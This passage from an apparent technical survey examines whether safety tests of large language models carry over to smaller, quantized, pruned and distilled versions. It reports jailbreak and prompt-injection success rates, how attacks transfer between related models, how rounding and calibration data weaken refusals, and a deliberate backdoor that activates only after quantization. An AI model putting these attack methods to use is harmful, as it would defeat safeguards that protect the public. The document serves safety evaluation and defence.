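Other studies find that small models are much easier to jailbreak. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave 12 models the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. With the templates, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 was 70.8% at 0.5B, 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. For Llama it was 65.6% at 1B, 53.8% at 3B and 17.4% at 70B. With plain requests, no model's rate exceeded 17%, so testing with those alone would have missed most of the gap.

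These models differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed 4-bit form and reached the large ones through hosted services, with different settings for word selection. The automatic judge's ratings also agreed less with a human reviewer's on the models that failed most. Even if every incoherent reply that the judge may have counted as a successful attack was really a failed one, the average attack success rate would be about 40% for the small models other than Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, compared with about 16% for the large ones. Judging errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but compression and settings might explain part of it. Only 25.4% of the attacks succeeded against Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, while 41.0% succeeded against the much larger Mixtral-8x7B.

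Llama 3.2 1B was the most resistant of the four Llama models in aiXamine and the least resistant of the three in Pal's experiment, likely because of the choice of attack. Some of aiXamine's attacks use encoded text, which a very small model may be unable to read. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), which covers 15 families of small models and 12 attack methods, also suggests that resistance depends on the attack. Attacks spread over several turns, which usually work on large models, often failed on small ones. However, direct requests succeeded against two 1.6B versions of StableLM 76% and 61% of the time, roughly four times as often as against the 12B version.

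A strong enough attack can also remove the effect of size. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), attacks that conceal the purpose of a request eventually succeeded on 99% of targets for Qwen3 1.7B, 96% for the 4B model and 97% for the 8B model. They succeeded on 73% for another 4B model from the same family with different post-training. The difference between the two 4B models was much larger than any difference among the first three models.

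#### Where the smaller model does better

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how 25 models responded to 1,200 harmful requests in their original wording and in a restyled form. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Original wording | Restyled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 6.14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.16 | 3.73 |
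| GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.06 | 9.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 8.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.88 | 23.26 |

GPT-5 gave about 74 unsafe answers to the restyled requests and GPT-5 nano gave about 18, a gap too wide to be chance. But in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family, the smaller model did much worse than the larger one. The study suggests that small models may miss the meaning of an unusual request, or may refuse when unsure. If they are missing the meaning, their safety advantage could disappear when the next version understands such requests better.

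Results on prompt injection are mixed too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. Haiku had reasoning switched on and the other two had it off, so size wasn't the only difference between them. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studied models that sort search results and found that larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were usually easier to hijack. The smallest Qwen was an exception, and was hijacked 99.9% of the time in one setting.

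*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little connection between robustness and either size or capability in an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attacks. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but their robustness did not differ in proportion.

#### Errors of fact and conflicting instructions

Size is a better guide to factual error, because a small model has less room to store facts. The difference between o3 and o4-mini is typical. OpenAI released both on the same day and ran the same tests on them. Higher scores are better except in the row on false answers.

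| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Known human-written jailbreaks: safe answers | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short factual questions: correct answers | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Short factual questions: false answers | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Obeying the system's instructions over the developer's | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Tutor keeps the solution from a student who tries to trick it | 0.91 | 0.69 |

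A test of o3's refusals would have predicted o4-mini's refusals well. But it would not have shown that o4-mini gets about four in five factual questions wrong, or that users can get it to ignore its instructions more easily than o3. A company that uses the small model as a tutor or help-desk agent probably cares more about those failures than about refusals.

#### Do relatives still resemble each other?

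*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal varies less within model families than between them, even across sizes and generations, and suggests that one snapshot can reasonably represent the rest of its family. However, the comparison covers few generations, and its results were not statistically significant. Even if families differ greatly from one another, models within a family can still differ by more than a developer can ignore.

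A model's test results may not carry over even to its direct successor. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the same one-shot persuasion attack succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Someone who relied on Fable 5's result would have underestimated the attack's success rate on Fable 5.1 by a factor of 18.

### Do attacks on one model work on its relatives?

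Attacks that work on one model often work on larger and smaller models in the same family. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an automated attacker against one model and then tried it on others.

| Trained against | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 87.84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 64.15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b | 43.19% |
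| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 76.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B | 80.50% |

The attacker trained against the small Qwen did better against the large Qwen than against small models from other families. The attacker trained against the large Gemma did slightly better against the 4B Gemma than against the large one, though some of that success may reflect the 4B model's general weakness rather than anything the two Gemmas share. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer effectively within families, both from small models to large ones and from large to small.

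The asymmetry is stronger for attacks found by people. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Haiku worked on Opus no more than 10% of the time, and none of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Models choose their words partly at random, so many attacks failed when retried on the model they had originally beaten. A transfer rate well below 100% can therefore still be high.

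In this competition, an attack that beat the most robust model in a family was likely to beat the less robust ones too. In most families, it is therefore worth looking for attacks on the flagship first, but the flagship isn't always the most robust model. When a smaller model is more robust, attacks found on it may be more useful.

A developer can estimate how far two models' weaknesses will overlap. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They recorded how each model represented 10,000 harmless prompts internally and linked every prompt to the 100 that the model represented most similarly. If *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is

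|*G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub>| / |*G*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *G*<sub>2</sub>|,

the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers then ran 10,329 attack prompts on each model, ten times per prompt. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no very similar pair had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't show that a model is safe from its relative's attacks.

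Repeating each attack on a smaller model matters because one safe answer is weak evidence that an attack on a larger model has failed to carry over. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) made 30,000 attack prompts against three large models and tried them on six very small ones, mostly from other families. Transfer rates varied widely, but attacks often produced at least a few unsafe answers in 20 tries, whereas harmless prompts almost never produced one.

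### Which findings carry from large to small

| Finding on the larger model | What follows for the smaller one |
|---|---|
| Far below a danger threshold, with refusals off, in the same generation | Presume that it passes too, once cheap tests in the same subject confirm that it is weaker |
| Just below a threshold, or a pass by an older flagship | Test it directly |
| An attack works | Presume that the attack works until repeated trials show otherwise |
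| Attacks fail | Presume nothing |
| A good balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Presume nothing |
| Few factual errors, or instructions obeyed reliably | Expect worse results and measure them |

Most of the findings that don't carry over from the largest model to a smaller one come from automated tests, which a developer can repeat on every size. Human red teamers could start on the smaller model with the attacks that worked on the largest, then spend their remaining time looking for weaknesses the largest is unlikely to share, such as complying with short, direct requests that a larger model would recognise as harmful and refuse.

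## What do quantization and pruning do to safety?

S's test results should be a better guide to Q than F's were to S, because Q is only a rounded copy of S. This is mostly true for dangerous capabilities. Rounding rarely makes a model better at anything, so S's score is usually an upper limit for Q's. Refusals are less predictable. A 4-bit copy can refuse more or less often than its original, and a copy that refuses less can still do well on ordinary quality tests.

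### Rounding four weights

A block might contain the weights 0.053, −0.021, 0.008 and 0.140. A simple method sets the step size to 0.140/7 = 0.02, so that the largest weight becomes 7, the largest whole number available.

| Weight | Divided by the step | Stored as | Used as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.053 | 2.65 | 3 | 0.06 | +0.007 |
| −0.021 | −1.05 | −1 | −0.02 | +0.001 |
| 0.008 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.008 |
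| 0.140 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.14 | 0 |

Rounding changes no weight by more than half a step, but one large weight makes the step larger for every weight in its block. If the last weight were 0.70, the step would be 0.1 and the first three weights would become 0.1, 0 and 0. Practical methods therefore use small blocks, each with its own step. Blocks of 64 weights are common, and Nvidia's 4-bit format NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. With 8 bits, the whole numbers go up to 127, so the step for the original block would be about 18 times smaller.

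Two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text called calibration data to limit the damage from rounding. Software can also round numbers the model computes as it runs, including the key-value cache, its working record of the conversation so far.

### Why refusals can change when quality doesn't

People who quantize a model usually check its benchmark scores or its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Both are averages over many words and abilities. A refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the reply and, inside the model, on a small part of its activity. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, express the difference as

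SNR<sub>refusal</sub> = *α* × SNR<sub>all</sub>,

where SNR is the strength of the model's internal signal divided by the strength of the rounding noise, and *α* compares the average signal in the directions that matter for refusal with the average over all directions. If *α* is 0.01, noise that is only 1% as strong as the overall signal is as strong as the refusal signal. The researchers suggest values between 0.001 and 0.01, which would explain results such as Mistral-7B's. With its cache at 4 bits, that model lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

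The pattern of the rounding errors can also affect safety, not just their size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and to a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. Kaya then made copies with errors of the same size in a different pattern, by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. These copies differed from the original by only 1.1 points on average, which could be chance. A copy with half the real rounding error in every weight complied 5.8 points less often than the original, although it predicted text about as well. So the effect came from the particular rounding errors, which differ with every method and model.

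The 4-bit Llama hadn't become better at recognising harm, since it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya forced replies to begin with the first words of a compliant answer, the original model gave harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%.

For Kaya's 8-bit copies, the judge's verdict in the forced-start test changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and the overall rates barely moved. So a customer who finds a few requests that Q answers and S refuses hasn't yet shown that Q is less safe.

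### What calibration data can do

Calibration preserves the behavior that the sample text exercises. If the sample contains only computer code, calibration doesn't specifically protect refusals. Some methods also train the model on the sample during quantization, which can do much more damage.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with AQLM, a method that includes some fine-tuning, using just ten examples. The original model complied with 0.3% of a set of harmful requests. After quantization, it complied with 18.5% when the ten examples were harmless and 77.4% when they were harmful. Ten examples that contained no toxic content but taught the model to obey raised the rate to 75.5%, so screening the data for offensive text wouldn't have been enough to keep the model safe.

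The table gives attack success rates for the same model with harmless examples. AWQ involves no training, and the last column shows the researchers' proposed repair.

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

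The three quantization methods that include training damage safety almost as much at 8 bits as at 4. Rounding is much finer at 8 bits, so if it were the main cause, the damage should be much smaller there. Most of the damage at these two precisions therefore probably comes from the training, which makes it a fine-tuning problem. Below 4 bits, rounding clearly adds to the damage.

Chen and colleagues also report a 42.4% success rate against the 4-bit AWQ copy, using an attack that varies how the model picks its words. The original model was already vulnerable to this attack, with success rates of 18.2% to 29.8% across six settings, compared with 30.3% to 42.4% for the 4-bit copy. The increase of 4.5 to 17.3 points, depending on the setting, is serious but far smaller than a comparison with 0.3% would suggest. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from about 10% to between 15% and 18%.

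The Q-resafe repair has three steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, and collect both answers.
2. Estimate which weights matter most for safety, by multiplying each weight by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's predictions.
3. Train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers, changing only those weights.

When the repair could change 60% of the weights, it took 1.2 GPU-hours and lowered the attack success rate at 4 bits to 1.8%, compared with 13.9% when it could change only 20%. The hosting company could repair Q this way because it has S to copy from, but the result would be a newly trained model that needs its own tests.

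### Languages other than English

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested five quantization methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On two sets of harmful requests in English, most changes were small. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 9.7% of one set at full precision, 9.0% after AWQ and 11.0% after GPTQ. The changes were larger on a set run in three languages. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from the same Llama model.

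| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 82.3 | 14.6 | 30.4 |
| 8-bit whole numbers (LLM.int8()) | 83.1 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ with critical weight protection | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

GPTQ halved the share of safe answers in Korean and Arabic while lowering the English share by less than five points. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the share by about seven points in Korean and nine in Arabic but barely changed it in English. Some of the lost safe answers may have been replaced by nonsense rather than harmful answers, because the judge had a separate category for nonsense. Gemma quantized with a method called SmoothQuant produced only nonsense, which two of the automatic graders scored as a 100% attack success rate, so it helps to read some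 of the answers when relying on such graders.

Critical weight protection keeps the weights most relevant to safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. It scores each weight by how sensitive the model's safety and fairness losses are to it, minus how sensitive the model's general ability is to it. The main version protects 60% of the weights, for an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. This is larger than an ordinary 8-bit copy, which was already close to the original. A version that protects only 20% averages 6.4 bits. It complied with 6.7% of the requests in the English set above, fewer than the original did, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

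In Korean, the repaired model gave safe answers four times as often as the original, which is odd because keeping weights as they were should at best restore the original behaviour. Testing the repaired model on harmless Korean requests would show whether it had started refusing more requests of every kind.

### Copies that pass a quality check

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for quantized copies that kept their quality scores while their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points, because these were the most likely to go unnoticed. The study found ten among 45 copies of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights, though one of the ten had lost slightly more quality than the strict definition allowed. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points while its main text-quality score rose by 8.5.

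Seven of the ten were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, all at 4 bits. The other three were among 12 copies at 2 or 3 bits in GGUF, a family of formats popular on personal computers. None of the 22 GGUF copies at 4 bits or more was among the ten, though Kadadekar still rejected one 4-bit copy after further checks. Kaya likewise found no significant change in either model tested with Q4_K_M, the same 4-bit GGUF format.

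However, the two studies disagree about AWQ and GPTQ, even on the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B had refusal rates 23 and 21 points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks. The disagreement could be because Kadadekar tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, or because the two studies' copies were made with different software. Either way, knowing that two files are both "a 4-bit GPTQ copy" isn't enough to apply one file's safety result to the other.

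Measurements inside the models haven't removed the need to test their responses. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of copies that still refused and copies that didn't. Kaya recommends comparing each copy with its original on the same prompts, and including an 8-bit copy to show how much of the change is noise. For Q this would take a few hundred prompts and no human testers.

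### The precisions that companies serve

The best published comparison for a large model is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection published Beam's 501 billion weights in three precisions and tested refusals in each. Reflection serves the NVFP4 version.

| | 16 bits | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

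This is good evidence that 4-bit serving needn't weaken refusals. Reflection calibrated the NVFP4 version on 1,000 long transcripts, mostly of software engineering, so even a narrow sample did no visible harm. But Reflection did the conversion carefully, comparing several recipes, choosing the one whose predictions stayed closest to the original's, and rounding only part of the network. The figures also average all areas of harm, so a rise in one area could hide a drop in another.

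Most reports on these formats cover only ordinary ability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that NVFP4 lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion weights and by 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an NVFP4 copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points in mathematics and 1.3 in general knowledge. These numbers don't measure refusals, though a host that saw them would reasonably call the copies nearly as good as the originals.

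OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a simpler case because their native format, MXFP4, is already 4-bit, so safety tests in that format cover the version people download. Converting another model to MXFP4 can still change its behavior. Kaya's MXFP4 copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a jailbreak compliance rate 16 points lower than the original's.

#### Compressing the cache

A host can change a model's refusals without changing its weights, by storing the model's cache at lower precision. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, widely used serving software, with the cache in one of two 8-bit floating-point formats. The coarser format turned 30.3% of the model's refusals into compliance, and the finer one turned 7.1%. A simulated cache with evenly spaced 8-bit values turned only 0.2%, so ordinary noise is unlikely to explain either result.

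A 4-bit cache affected models very differently. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Keeping the cache for Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its loss to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. This did little for Mistral-7B, which benefited more from smaller blocks. The researchers' procedure for finding the right fix takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model.

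Customers are even less likely to learn about a compressed cache than about compressed weights, because compressing the cache leaves the published weights unchanged. Beam's NVFP4 version keeps its cache at 16 bits but also supports 8 bits. An operator who switches to the 8-bit cache should repeat the refusal tests.

### How the early findings have held up

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) shaped the early view that moderate quantization is mostly harmless. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, it found that Llama 2 models at 4 bits or more kept or improved their fairness, and that quantization was generally safer than pruning. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites it as finding that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and that 4 bits sometimes did better than coarser compression.

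Later work confirms that very low precision harms safety and that quantization can improve or worsen it. It also mostly supports using 8-bit weights, with the AWQ results of Chen and colleagues as the main exception. But it contradicts the idea that 4 bits is safe in general, since some 4-bit copies keep their refusals and others lose most of them.

The choice of model can matter more than the precision. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that five models at 16 bits refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a larger difference than quantization made in any of them. Two became substantially less safe at 4 bits, including Meditron-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%.

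### Pruning

Pruning's effect on safety depends on which parts of the model it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can compromise its safety, while *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) proposes pruning as a way to make models safer. A model's refusals can depend on a few neurons, and removing those does great damage to its safety. Removing parts that mainly contribute to harmful answers could make the model safer.

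Ordinary pruning can unintentionally remove part of a model's refusal behavior. A common method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input on sample text, then removes the lowest scorers. Suppose a weight of 0.14 has a typical input of 0.1, and a weight of 0.03 has a typical input of 2. Their scores are 0.014 and 0.06, so the method removes the first weight. If that weight's input becomes large only when someone makes a harmful request, and the sample contained no such requests, the method has removed part of a refusal because the weight scored low on the sample.

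The 2025 study tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using pruning methods that choose which parts of the model to skip for each prompt. One method preserves the parts important for refusal when it detects a hostile prompt. At a pruning ratio of 30%, models pruned this way had refusal rates up to 50% higher than those pruned with the ordinary version of the method, for the same amount of computing, so the percentage pruned is a poor guide to safety.

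A developer could also make the original model less fragile. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, trained four models so that their safety depended less on a few components. The models became much harder to break by pruning. They also resisted many ordinary jailbreaks better, with attack success falling by up to 90%. This could help developers who publish weights, since they can't control what others will remove. But a method that resists pruning meant to break a model still needs to be tested against the pruning that hosts do.

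### Models that misbehave only after quantization

The changes described so far are accidental, but someone can also cause them on purpose. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, and in 2025 they extended the attack to the GGUF format. The attack is possible because many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same 4-bit values, so an attacker can publish weights that seem harmless but become harmful when rounded.

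If quantization changes a model's behaviour by accident, the full-precision model's test results still give a rough idea of what to expect from the quantized version. Those results are worthless when the change is deliberate, because the maker designed the full-precision model to pass. The danger is greatest with weights from an unknown publisher. A company that downloads such a model should test the exact quantized file it plans to use, including for behaviour unrelated to refusals, such as writing insecure code.

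### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous or private information by training it further, a process called unlearning. Most methods change the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other knowledge and abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization can undo those changes because it rounds the weights. A model that seemed to have forgotten the material at full precision recovered about 89% of it after quantization.

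If unlearning moves the first of the four weights above from 0.053 to 0.056, both values round to 0.06 and the change disappears. When weights are spread evenly, a change of size *d* has about a *d*/*s* chance of moving a weight to a new rounded value, where *s* is the step. For a change of 0.003 and a step of 0.02, the chance is 15%, so about 85% of such changes vanish. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the condition for failure as changes smaller than half a step. That condition seems too broad, since a change of nearly half a step would survive almost half the time. At 8 bits, the step in this example is smaller than the change, so far more of the unlearning would survive.

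Newer unlearning methods are better at keeping knowledge removed after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of removed knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. The score for remaining knowledge rose from about 19 to 29 on a set of news articles but fell from about 31 to 25 on a set of books.

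Unlearning is thus an exception to the rule that S's capabilities set an upper limit for Q's. If the developer used unlearning to keep S below a biology threshold, the full-precision test could understate Q's capabilities in biology. The developer should repeat that test on 4-bit copies in the common formats before publishing the weights, because published weights can't be recalled.

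## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's safety?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Here S is the student and F is the teacher. F affected S's weights only through those outputs, so S isn't a copy of F in the way that Q is a rounded copy of S, and it may or may not refuse what F refuses.

### Finished answers and feedback

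A student can learn from its teacher's answers or from the teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. The first method, called off-policy distillation, trains S to reproduce answers that F has already written. For each prompt *x* and answer *y*, training aims to reduce −log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y* | *x*), which reaches zero only when S has a probability of 1 of writing exactly *y*.

In the second form, on-policy distillation, S writes the answer itself. At each word, the software compares the probabilities that S and F give to every possible next word *v*, and adjusts S to reduce

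Σ *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) log [*p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>F</sub>(*v*)].

Suppose a user asks for malware and the reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". F gives these words probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, while S gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The sum is then about 1.68, a large penalty that pushes S towards refusing. F's probabilities can also teach S to break off after it has written "Sure", which F's finished answers can't do because F almost never starts with "Sure". Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, give this as a reason to prefer feedback for passing on safety.

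Feedback requires more access to the teacher than finished answers do, since anyone can collect finished answers as text from a chat service. For feedback, the developer needs F's probabilities for text that S wrote. If the two models divide text into different tokens, the developer also has to match the tokens up.

### Learning the skill without the refusals

If all the training prompts are about mathematics and code, none of them warrants a refusal from F, so a student with F's skill and none of its refusals would fit the data perfectly. Training can also weaken a student's existing refusals of harmful requests, because it changes weights that help produce those refusals and the formulas above don't penalise losing them.

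A student that learns to reason at length may also stop refusing requests it used to refuse, because it learns to start every reply by working on the problem. An ordinary chat model usually refuses in its first few words, whereas a reasoning model writes out its thoughts first. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that DeepSeek's R1 models usually refused only if their reasoning had considered safety and judged the request unsafe.

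Adding the teacher's safe answers to the data doesn't fully solve this. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on safe responses from R1 still produced harmful ones. The researchers traced this to the reasoning in the training data, where R1 sometimes failed to identify a request as harmful or went back and forth on whether to help. Removing every example with such reasoning would have left only 6.6% of the data. A developer that checks only the teacher's final answers can miss this problem.

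### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with six students of 1.5 to 70 billion weights built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines two of the students, which DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 finished answers from R1. Late in R1's training, DeepSeek rewarded safe responses using a scoring model trained on 106,000 labelled examples, but the study found no documented safety training for the students.

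DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), presents the students as a way to give more people access to powerful AI while using less energy, and reports that they reason better than the instruction-tuned originals. DeepSeek describes R1's safety as moderate, so even a student that copied its behaviour perfectly would have had weaknesses.

The 70B student is the best test of whether distillation removes refusals, because DeepSeek started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues compared the student with the original Llama and with R1. The table shows the percentage of safe responses from each model.

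| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Deceptive messages to a chosen victim | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests, though with 377 prompts the gap on cyberattacks could be due to chance. On the first and third tests it was also less safe than its teacher, so results from either parent model would have overstated the student's safety. The student fully answered 94.8% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 96.8% for Llama, so it hadn't simply become more willing to answer everything.

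*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in safety under attack. When harmful requests included added text that imitated a model starting to comply, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 58.6% of the time against the student, compared with 7.9% against Llama. The paper lists the original model as Llama 3.1 rather than 3.3, so the comparison may involve a slightly different model from the one DeepSeek used.

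#### Results in Chinese

The only test here that covers all six students is in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each student with the instruction-tuned version of the model it was built on. In the table, each arrow goes from the instruction-tuned model's figure to the student's.

| Model | Risky content identified (%) | Risky questions refused (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
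|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Four of the six students became worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, and all six became worse at recognising discrimination, the 7B model by 25 points. But four students gave fewer harmful answers. The percentages fit a set of about 460 questions, which would mean the 14B student gave only six harmful answers. The 70B student, which did badly in English, refused more often than Llama in Chinese and gave half as many harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese text in R1's answers helped the 8B Llama student, and it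 may have helped the 70B student too.

Some of these comparisons don't measure a loss of safety. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek built the 14B and 32B students from base models, which lack the chat training of the versions in the table. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* names the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point of the 8B student, although Zhang and colleagues name the instruction-tuned version. If it was the base version, the student had no refusal training to lose, and the gap shows only that it learned less about safety from R1's answers than it would have from Meta's own training.

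Fairly little extra training reduced the weaknesses, and DeepSeek could have done something similar before the release. Zhang and colleagues trained R1 and all six students further on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and step-by-step reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 percentage points overall, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

#### The aiXamine comparison

In the aiXamine project, Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with the student built on it. The student scored 73.4 for handling harmful requests, compared with Llama's 96.6, and 43.9 for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 55.4. The teacher, R1, scored 97.4 on harmful requests, although the researchers tested a later update of it. As with the 70B student, good scores for both the teacher and the original model would have been a misleading guide to the student's safety.

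The largest drop, from 56.9 to 2.6, was in "adversarial robustness", which measures whether a model can still classify a text, for example as positive or negative, after small changes to the wording. It does not measure refusals. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on finished answers, which they argue makes a student so confident in its teacher's exact words that small changes cause it to make mistakes.

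I doubt that this explains most of it. The tasks have two or three answers to choose from, so a model that guessed would score between about 33 and 50. A score of 2.6 suggests that the student usually gave no answer the software could read. The project cut off replies at 2,048 tokens, which long reasoning can easily use up. A later R1 student, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on the same test, so neither the cut-off nor training on R1's answers always causes such a low score.

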